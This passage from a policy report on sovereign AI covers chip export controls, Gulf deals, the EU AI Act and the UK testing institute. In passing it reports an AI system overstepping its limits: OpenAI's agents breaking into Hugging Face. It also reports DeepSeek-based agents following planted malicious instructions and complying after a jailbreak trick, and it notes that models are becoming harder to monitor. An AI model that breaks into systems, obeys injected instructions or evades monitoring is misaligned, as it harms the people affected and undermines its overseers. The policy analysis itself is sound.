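- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for American customers.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. Running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, these would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 70% of what DeepSeek V3 took. At that rate, they would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to train a small model or test ideas, but not enough to train a frontier model.

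Early signs suggest that the rule will hurt Chinese developers. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but one person said the launch could now slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months.

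These are forecasts from the first days of the rule, and Moonshot's assumes a complete cutoff. Z.ai was also late because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* attributes the firms' problems to both the chip rule and the American companies' measures. If Chinese releases do slow down in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay the US government caused. Meanwhile, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs as well as models about three or four times larger.

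### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf states have the money and energy for huge data centres. They also have security ties to the United States and do a lot of business with China, so both powers want them as customers.

The UAE's best-known national models are the Falcon family, from the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi. The institute published Falcon 40B as an open-weight model in 2023, then a version with 180 billion parameters. In September 2025 the state university MBZUAI and the Emirati company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model for subjects such as mathematics. It has only 32 billion parameters, and its developers saved most of the cost of training by starting from Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For the second version, in 2026, they used MBZUAI's own base model.

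Saudi Arabia launched Humain in May 2025. The company, owned by the country's sovereign wealth fund, builds data centres and develops ALLaM, a family of Arabic language models. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, use a mathematical model to study how a government should balance control against openness to foreign technology. They advise both Gulf states to invest heavily in their own data and computing power, and to stay open until the added risk outweighs the added benefit. But their model treats openness as a single quantity, and the Gulf states faced a harder choice because Washington offered them more American technology on condition that they used less from China.

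G42 was the first to accept that bargain. After the 2023 rule, it needed a licence for Nvidia chips, and the negotiations took months. Winter-Levy reports that G42 eventually sold its stakes in Chinese companies, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft.

The Diffusion rule would have turned this bargain into a standard list of conditions. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a company that wanted large numbers of chips to:

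- stop depending on Chinese advanced chips and networking equipment, and report Chinese investors;
- deny unescorted access to people who had worked for China's government, military or intelligence services;
- keep the parameters of powerful closed models on separate machines and limit how fast data could leave them;
- get American permission before training such a model in most countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia;
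- prevent uses such as censorship and unlawful surveillance;
- count its chips for BIS twice a year and open its records to inspection.

Conditions like these act as regulation imposed from abroad. American export law still applies to a chip after it leaves the country, so a data centre in Abu Dhabi that breaks the terms can lose its licence and its supply of newer chips. Officials in Washington write the terms and can change them after an American election, while people in the UAE have no vote on them. But the Gulf governments negotiate and get something valuable in return. A ban on unlawful surveillance may also protect residents better than local law does. The conditions would also have given the UAE and Saudi Arabia detailed security rules for powerful models when neither had its own law on frontier models.

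The US rules were mostly about theft and Chinese influence. None of them required a company to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon. They covered Chinese hardware but not Chinese open-weight models, so they wouldn't have stopped K2 Think's developers from using Qwen.

Trump replaced the standard list with individual deals. During his visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. Humain announced an initial order of 18,000 Nvidia chips. AiNews quoted David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, as saying that chips leaking to China was not a risk "with a friend like Saudi Arabia".

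The licences still took another six months. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Each allocation equals about 88,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, well over the 50,000 that the Diffusion rule would have allowed each country without special conditions. The department said both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but gave few details, so outsiders can't tell whether the new terms are as strict as the old list. Under the November 2026 rule, shipments to both countries still need licences, so Washington keeps its leverage.

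### Chinese models in the United States

American officials have also begun to discourage the use of Chinese models. CAISI, the government's testing centre, published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

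A company choosing a model can use these results to decide whether to add its own protections or pick another model. The results don't show that Chinese origin is the cause. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, including an American one. Lutnick nevertheless used the evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American technology, so its position is awkward when it tests foreign competitors, even if its measurements are accurate.

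The evaluation imposed no restrictions, and American companies kept adopting Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the trend (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The report found that start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, chose these models because they were good, cheap and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

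Running a downloaded model on a company's own servers removes most concerns about data and supply. Weak safeguards and possible hidden behaviour are better reasons for concern, and both justify testing any open-weight model before it is used in a power station, whoever made it. The administration's voluntary review doesn't do this because it exempts open-weight models. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies in August they were considering including them. The House proposal would therefore tighten the rules because of competition with China, without applying them to an equally risky American model.

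### Do the controls buy time for safety?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic defended chip controls on safety grounds. He argued that well-enforced controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to learn how models work internally before building much more powerful ones. This plan works only if the controls slow China, the lead lasts until the most dangerous models arrive, and Americans choose caution when they could move further ahead.

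Controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to rent chips in Malaysia if they could buy enough at home. But Kimi K3 still largely caught up with the newest American models in July 2026. Smuggling is one reason the controls have had less effect than intended. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records. In December 2025, on the same day that Trump announced his decision to allow H200 sales to China, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

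The controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Chinese leaders wanted self-reliance long before the controls began in 2022, but the controls made it more urgent and gave Huawei customers who might have preferred Nvidia. The controls can thus widen the American lead for a few years and shrink it later. That improves safety overall only if the dangerous period in AI development comes soon and the United States uses the early years well.

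A country that imposes restrictions can also lose influence over technical standards. *Techno-nationalism's paradox in international standard setting* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found that American sanctions on Huawei reduced the relative influence of American companies in 3GPP, the international body that writes standards for mobile networks. Engineers shape a standard by working with engineers from other companies, so a country that limits contact with a major participant also limits what its own engineers can achieve. In 2020 the Commerce Department had to issue a rule confirming that American companies could share technology with Huawei in standards bodies. The finding may not carry over fully to AI, since a ban on selling chips doesn't stop engineers from attending standards meetings. But common methods for testing dangerous models would depend on similar cooperation, and the United States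 would want influence over those methods.

There is little sign that the federal government has used any time gained from chip controls to write safety rules. Biden's reporting requirement for large models lasted less than fifteen months. Trump cited the lead over China as a reason to postpone a voluntary review in May 2026, and two months later Sacks used the arrival of a close Chinese rival to argue against slowing down. Together, these arguments would rule out slowing down whether the US lead was large or small. Trump's December 2025 order also tried to stop states from using the time to regulate. California already had its law by then, and New York and Illinois later enacted theirs, but the main arguments for the three laws didn't depend on chip controls.

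Private companies may have used some of the lead for extra testing, though nobody can measure what they would have done with a closer rival. The Diffusion rule's requirement to protect the parameters of powerful closed models was the clearest opportunity for a binding rule. BIS formally removed that requirement on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips.

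## European Union: the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union (EU) has stricter binding rules for frontier models than the United States or China, although nearly all of those models come from outside Europe. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. In late 2023 France and Germany, which each had a promising young AI company, tried to replace the planned duties for models with codes of conduct, and got part of what they wanted. In 2026 the EU postponed much of the rest of the Act to become more competitive, but left the duties for models almost unchanged.

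### How language models entered the Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated AI by use. Software for screening job applicants, for example, would count as high-risk, and its makers would have to test and document it. The draft set no specific duties for the makers of models that could screen applicants and do many other tasks. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected Parliament then took their own positions, and the three institutions had to agree on one text.

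| Stage | Models covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | None as such | Duties for particular uses only |
| Council, December 2022 | General-purpose systems that could serve a high-risk use | The high-risk rules, once the Commission had adapted them |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Every foundation model, including open ones | Assess and reduce risks, test, document and register the model |
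| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Every foundation model | Publish a description of the model and follow a code of conduct, with no fines at first |
| Final agreement, December 2023 | Every general-purpose model, in two tiers | Documentation for most models; testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable |

The Council adopted its position on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, so its text reflected earlier debates. The text had two large gaps. It let a developer avoid the high-risk rules by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions. It also exempted small and medium-sized companies.

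Parliament voted six months later, when ChatGPT was already famous. Its text put duties on every "foundation model", roughly what the final Act calls a general-purpose model, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The text made no allowance for size, so a start-up would have had much the same duties as OpenAI. More than 150 European executives, from companies such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus, warned in an open letter that it would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

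By October 2023 the negotiators were moving towards a compromise that would place extra duties on only the most capable models. The talks broke down on November 10 because France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. About a week later the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper. Developers would publish model cards, short documents on what a model can do and where it fails, and officials would consider penalties only after repeated breaches. The governments argued that the risk lies in how people use AI, not in the technology itself. They also wanted rules that would let European companies emerge in the global AI race.

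### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Mistral, founded in Paris in spring 2023, was the French government's main hope for a European rival to OpenAI. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised the company, held shares in it and sat on the government's committee on generative AI. He warned that the Act could kill Mistral. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the EU should regulate products rather than models, which is close to what the November paper proposed.

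Germany's counterpart was Aleph Alpha, a developer in Heidelberg. On November 6, 2023, four days before Germany helped block the rules, the company announced a funding round of more than $500 million, with investors including Bosch and SAP. The economy minister, Robert Habeck, welcomed the news and said that the best regulation would achieve little if Europe had no AI companies of its own.

Both companies had access to ministers, asked for lighter rules and saw their governments take up similar arguments. This is good circumstantial evidence of influence, but it doesn't prove that either company changed a minister's mind. Since 2022, many governments had preferred to regulate uses of AI, and much larger industrial companies had signed the June letter. American developers were also lobbying against strict rules for models. Italy joined France and Germany although it had no company comparable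 to Mistral. Mistral and Aleph Alpha probably didn't create the preference for light rules, but they gave France and Germany something specific to protect.

The institutions reached a deal on December 8, after three days of talks. The three governments failed to get self-regulation, since the duties were binding and carried fines. But the deal spared most models the heavier duties in Parliament's text, gave open-source developers exemptions, and made codes the usual way to comply. President Emmanuel Macron still complained three days later that Europe risked regulating "things that we will no longer produce or invent", and that British companies wouldn't face the same rules.

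The argument about European champions soon looked weaker. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the Act in Parliament, said that the talk of champions seemed to have been a front for American lobbying. That probably goes too far, because Mistral had its own reasons to want light rules. But the AI Now Institute's *Europe Needs an EC-Led AI Plan for the People and the Planet* also uses Mistral as an example of a European start-up that ended up partly funded by Big Tech. Later in 2024, Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest models. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the Act's duties began to apply, so the Act clearly hadn't put it out of business.

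### Two tiers of duties

The developer of any general-purpose model has to:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do;
- have a policy for respecting EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data;
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

The Act puts further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Officials presume that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

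A model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to belong in the upper tier. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold, but can argue that the model isn't dangerous. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the upper tier, for instance because of what it can do or how many businesses use it. The Commission can change the threshold too, subject to a veto by Parliament or the Council, so the EU doesn't have to reopen the Act as models grow.

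Open-source developers don't have to write the technical documentation or appoint a representative if they publish the parameters under a free licence. They still need a copyright policy and a data summary. The exemption doesn't cover models in the upper tier, which makes sense because publishing a dangerous model makes it harder to control. American officials, by contrast, left open-weight models out of their review.

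The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set two compute thresholds. A model generally counts as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A company that adapts someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which few companies do. Singapore's team used roughly 1% when it adapted a Llama model, so a European start-up that adapts an American or Chinese model on a similar scale usually has no duties under this part of the Act.

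### Who the tiers reach

When the negotiators chose the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, very few models exceeded it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra. Mistral's first model, with 7 billion parameters, was far below the threshold. The threshold therefore put the costly duties on American companies and at first spared the two European ones. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, so the French company reached the upper tier within eight months of the deal.

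Public projects mostly stay in the lower tier. Apertus, the Swiss model, is below the threshold and fully open, so it qualifies for the exemptions. Meta's largest Llama 3 model is also open-weight, but it is in the upper tier because it exceeds the threshold.

The threshold works less well for Chinese developers, who have learned to do more with less compute. Training DeepSeek V3 took about a third of the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 floating-point operations by the usual formula. Both were among the best open-weight models of their time. Unless the Commission designates such models as posing systemic risk, the Act requires less testing from their developers than from Mistral. The negotiators surely didn't intend this, and it gets harder to defend as Chinese models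 approach the frontier.

### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties in general terms. It requires a developer to assess systemic risks, for example, but doesn't explain how. Independent experts wrote the details in a Code of Practice, with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Commission published the Code on July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it follows the law.

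The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only developers in the upper tier need the last one. Under it, a developer goes through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework that says in advance how much risk it will accept.
2. For each new model it examines four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.
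3. It tests the model, usually with the help of outside evaluators, and compares the results with the limits in its framework.
4. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards or holds the model back.
5. It sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
6. After release it keeps watching for problems. It must report serious damage to critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

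The AI Office doesn't have to approve the model before release. Each developer also sets its own limits, so two companies could test equally carefully and accept different levels of danger. The policy DeepSeek published in December 2026 covers the same four dangers, which may be a sign that the code influences companies that haven't signed it.

Twenty-six companies had signed the code by August 1, 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. No major Chinese developer had signed.

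On July 3, just before the code appeared, Mensch and more than 40 other European executives asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties, including those for general-purpose models, to show that Europe was serious about competitiveness. The US government had also objected to the code. A Commission spokesman said the next day that there would be no pause, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2 as planned. Mistral signed the code despite having asked for the pause.

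### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring the duties until August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now demand documents, access models for testing, order a company to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also take a model off the European market. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

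OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a few weeks before the AI Office's powers took effect. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. Benifei wanted the AI Office to be more active, but it is small for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the policy group Pour Demain to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

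On August 24 the office sent its first formal questions to developers. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Officials expected companies to have their documentation ready and to have signed the code or found another way to comply. Developers in the upper tier also got questions about their additional duties. Mätzler writes that supervision had been very cooperative before August.

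The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This approach is slower than that of the American government, which cut off Anthropic's models overnight in June, but the Commission acts under a published law and companies can challenge its decisions in court.

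Uuk also describes an open letter from safety groups, two members of Parliament and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It urged EU leaders to take further action, up to fines and removal from the market, if the answers are unsatisfactory. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare. A developer reports its own training compute and many of its test results, and the EU has little means of checking either. More staff would help, but the office would also need computing power and people who can run difficult tests.

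### Money for European models

The Commission has been funding European AI while it writes the rules. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, which are data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The EU planned to support up to five of them, together with national governments and private investors. By June the Commission had received 76 proposals from 16 countries. With these data centres, a European developer could train a frontier model without renting an American company's machines, although the chips would almost certainly come from Nvidia or another American designer.

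A gigafactory would also bring its users under the EU's strictest rules for models. 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about three days. A three-month training run would reach 3 × 10^26 FLOP, thirty times the threshold.

OpenEuroLLM is the EU's nearest equivalent to a national language model. Twenty universities, companies and computing centres, including Aleph Alpha, started it in February 2025 to build open-source models for all the EU's official languages. Its budget is €37.4 million, of which the EU pays €20.6 million. The full €37.4 million is less than 0.2% of the planned gigafactory fund, although OpenEuroLLM can also use public supercomputers. Its models may serve Latvian or Maltese speakers well, but the project can't be expected to catch up with OpenAI.

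On June 3, 2026 the Commission proposed a larger package to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty. The debate beforehand had centred on whether a planned law on cloud computing and AI should shut out foreign suppliers. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026) argued against excluding companies by nationality, on the grounds that the United States and its partners control the only computing technology that can currently be used to build frontier AI. The group, which generally favours lighter regulation, instead wanted faster permits for data centres, more electricity and deeper capital markets.

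Nine days after the Commission published the package, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. The consultancy APCO's *AI Access as a Geopolitical Risk* (2026) says that European politicians and business leaders quickly saw that a president could do the same with other American models. The order made it much easier to argue for more European capacity.

Europe's reasons for wanting the capacity are less clear. Mügge (2024) argues in *EU AI sovereignty* that sovereignty can serve opposite aims. The EU may want it in order to do better in a supposed AI race, or to reject the logic of the race. Sovereignty can also set Europe against other powers, or citizens against large technology companies, including European ones. A government that wants to do better in the race builds the biggest data centre it can afford and drops rules that slow its companies. One that rejects the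 race might pay for small public models, enforce strict rules on everyone and accept that others will be first.

The EU does some of both. The gigafactories are part of a race, while OpenEuroLLM and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fit the second aim better. In *What is the point of AI made in Europe?* (2024), an article for a general audience, Mügge judges that competition with other countries has taken priority. Later events mostly support him. *Does Europe Really Have a Plan for Tech Sovereignty?*, published by Tech Policy Press, similarly complains that in the June package officials treat AI as an urgent geopolitical need and so skip the question of which technology Europe should develop and for whom.

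*The Misaligned Compass*, from the Irish think tank IIEA, lists public investment, European champions and lighter regulation as parts of a single Commission agenda. But support for European companies doesn't have to come with lighter regulation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the EU should combine rigorous rules with an aggressive industrial policy, because it can't uphold its rules credibly without strong companies of its own.

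### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The lighter regulation came in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. Parliament approved the final version on June 16, 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It took effect on July 27, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), less than a week before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

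Most of the changes concern AI other than general-purpose models. They are set out in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

- The rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For AI inside products such as medical devices, they start a year late, on August 2, 2028.
- AI in machinery moves to separate rules for machines.
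- Employers must support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.
- Medium-sized companies get some of the relief that small ones already had.
- A new ban covers systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It has applied since December 2, 2026.

The Omnibus leaves the two tiers, the duties and the 10^25 threshold for general-purpose models unchanged. It makes one small change to codes of practice. The Commission must publish its view of whether a code is adequate, but can no longer give the code general legal force across the EU. This matters little, since signing a code never gave a company a legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

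Supervision became stronger. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that companies build on their own models, such as ChatGPT, and AI inside very large online platforms. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and charge daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. Large American developers will therefore deal with one regulator in Brussels for both their models and their chatbots, and can't hope for a more lenient national authority.

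Officials gave two kinds of reasons for the delay, the first of them practical. The Omnibus cites late technical standards, which manufacturers can hardly follow before they are written, and delays in setting up national authorities. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcement.

The second is competition. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Cypriot minister called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union", and the Council traced the law to Mario Draghi's 2024 report. Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. In a September 2025 speech, he asked for a pause in the high-risk rules but said that the code for general-purpose models had clarified what companies must do.

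The lack of finished standards would have justified a delay even if Europe had no rivals, but it explains the length of the delay less well. According to Lawfare, the Commission first proposed letting the rules start earlier if standards were ready, whereas the final dates are fixed. Fixed dates give companies certainty, and the full delay even if the standards arrive early. Foreign competition probably made governments more willing to grant these terms.

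### Do strict rules pay for the EU?

An economic model offers one explanation for why the EU loosened some rules and kept others. *AI regulatory strategies for digital sovereignty* (Papyshev and Chan, 2026) uses game theory to study a regulator who wants European companies to have a larger share of their home market and Europe to have the best AI. Strict rules help with the first aim but hurt the second. Papyshev and Chan find that strict rules are rational only if they burden foreign companies more than European ones and the foreign lead is significant but not overwhelming.

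The following numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a European and an American company divide the market in proportion to the quality of their models, which is 40 for the European one and 60 for the American. A strict rule that lowers European quality by 5% and American quality by 20% leaves 38 and 48, which raises the European share from 40% to 44%. If the rule lowers the quality of both models by 20%, the share stays at 40% and customers get worse models. If the American lead is 95 to 5 at the start, the first rule raises the European share only from 5% to 5.9%, while nearly everyone in Europe uses a model that is a fifth worse. European companies that already match their rivals have little need for protection.

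The first condition fits the history well. Parliament's text in 2023 would have burdened Mistral as much as OpenAI, and France and Germany opposed it. They accepted a threshold that covered only American models at the time. In 2026 the EU delayed the high-risk rules, which burden European makers of machines and medical devices, and kept the rules whose cost falls mostly on American developers. *EU AI Policies and The Prize of Digital Sovereignty* also notes that high compliance costs disadvantage companies from outside the EU.

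But strict rules can also help large foreign companies, since they have more lawyers. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites dropped smaller technology suppliers and Google's relative position improved. The lower tier of the AI Act carries some of this risk, because a start-up has to pay for documentation and copyright advice out of a much smaller budget.

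*Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), by the American think tank ITIF, claims that rules like the EU's weaken American companies to China's advantage. The 10^25 threshold gives this claim some support, because efficient Chinese models can stay below it. But ITIF overstates the potential fines by citing a maximum of 7% of revenue, which applies to banned uses of AI. The maximum for breaking the rules on models is 3%.

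The second condition fits 2023 better than 2026. In December 2023 Mistral released an open-weight model that roughly matched the one behind the original ChatGPT, so Europe could reasonably hope to catch up. In 2026 American companies make the strongest models, Chinese companies make the best open-weight ones, and no European developer is close. If that lead is overwhelming, Papyshev and Chan's reasoning would favour lighter rules for general-purpose models, yet the EU kept its existing rules and began to enforce them.

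One explanation is that the rules have done little to reduce Europe's access to good models. Nearly all the leading American developers signed the code and stayed in the market. Microsoft's delayed launch of an AI assistant, which ITIF mentions, concerned the EU's competition rules for digital markets. Meta doesn't license some Llama models to Europeans, but its main dispute was over privacy law. The US government caused the largest loss of access so far, in June 2026.

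The other explanation is that the people who write the rules care about safety. A regulator who cares only about market share and access has no reason to worry about a model that helps someone build a weapon. In 2023 Parliament wanted duties for every model, although they would have hurt European companies, and the Omnibus reached its final vote after Mythos had shown what new models could do to computer networks. Papyshev and Chan explain the design of the rules, especially who bears the cost, better than they explain why the EU has them at all.

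Their first condition will be harder to meet if the EU's investments succeed. European companies that train large models in gigafactories will have the same duties as OpenAI and Google, and the same reasons to ask for relief as Mistral had in 2023. The Commission, which is paying for the gigafactories, could then propose a higher threshold without a new law.

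## United Kingdom: from a national model to a testing institute

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier models, and its government has never paid for the development of such a model. Its main contribution is a public institute that tests other countries' models before release, if the developers agree. The institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers announced in April 2023, partly to build national capability in language models. In 2024 a new government promised a law on the most powerful models, but it hasn't introduced one. The business secretary argued in December 2026 that Britain could lose access to those models if it passed such a law.

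### BritGPT and the taskforce

On February 22, 2023, twelve weeks after ChatGPT's release, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee questioned technology executives and academics for its inquiry *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Adrian Joseph, head of AI at the telecoms company BT, called for national investment in large language models, an idea soon nicknamed "BritGPT". He said Britain could fall behind large technology companies, and possibly China, in an arms race. Tech Monitor reported that Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton University, also wanted more national control over language models. It added that Britain had already sold several of its AI companies, including DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014.

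The March budget set aside about £900 million for a supercomputer and an AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power for researchers. On April 24 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak added £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the taskforce that had bought Covid vaccines. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* described its purpose as ensuring "sovereign capabilities" and making the country globally competitive. The taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for models and on buying AI for public services, which would give British companies customers.

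The announcement stopped short of promising a British ChatGPT, and it emphasised safety from the start. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said the greatest capability Britain could develop was in making such systems safe and reliable. The taskforce therefore had two missions that it could pursue separately.

### From building models to testing them

In June Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, who had written about both missions, to chair the taskforce. Hogarth had predicted in 2018 that states would compete to build AI, and two months before his appointment he published an essay calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". In the UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Sunak spoke of leadership in "AI safety and development", and Hogarth linked the job to a planned global summit on AI safety.

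By September ministers had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. On October 26, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, and said that companies had already trusted Britain with "privileged access to their models" (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). The institute opened the following week, during the Bletchley summit. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments couldn't regulate AI effectively until they understood it better. The taskforce's work on public services and national capability stayed with the science ministry.

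Cost probably explains much of this change, though ministers didn't give it as a reason. Sam Altman had said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, so the taskforce's budget would have paid for roughly one attempt at a model OpenAI already had. The same money could make Britain the leading government tester, because testing depends more on skilled staff and access than on owning thousands of chips. After Labour won the July 2024 election, it shelved £1.3 billion of the previous government's computing plans, including the supercomputer, saying that nobody had budgeted for them.

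In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He told Parliament that the new name better reflected its existing priorities, and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. The change came less than a month after President Trump returned to office, and days after Britain and the United States refused to sign a summit declaration in Paris. Kyle's wording would have reassured Republicans who associated "AI safety" with censorship. But he said the priorities had not changed, so the new name is weak evidence that Washington influenced the institute's tests. In a government press release on the change, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would keep working with the institute.

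### What the institute can and can't require

The institute has more than a hundred technical experts. A typical test before release works like this:

1. The developer agrees to give the institute access to a model that it hasn't released.
2. Testers measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping with biological weapons. They also try to get around the model's safeguards and watch for actions that nobody asked it to take.
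3. They report what they find to the developer, which can fix weaknesses before release.
4. The developer decides whether and when to release the model.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK's testing institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. In recent tests, two OpenAI tools completed the institute's hardest hacking exercise in five hours. British network operators could use that warning whether or not OpenAI changed anything.

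But every step depends on the developer's goodwill. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, hear about an incident, or get a company to act if it judges a model more dangerous than the company does.

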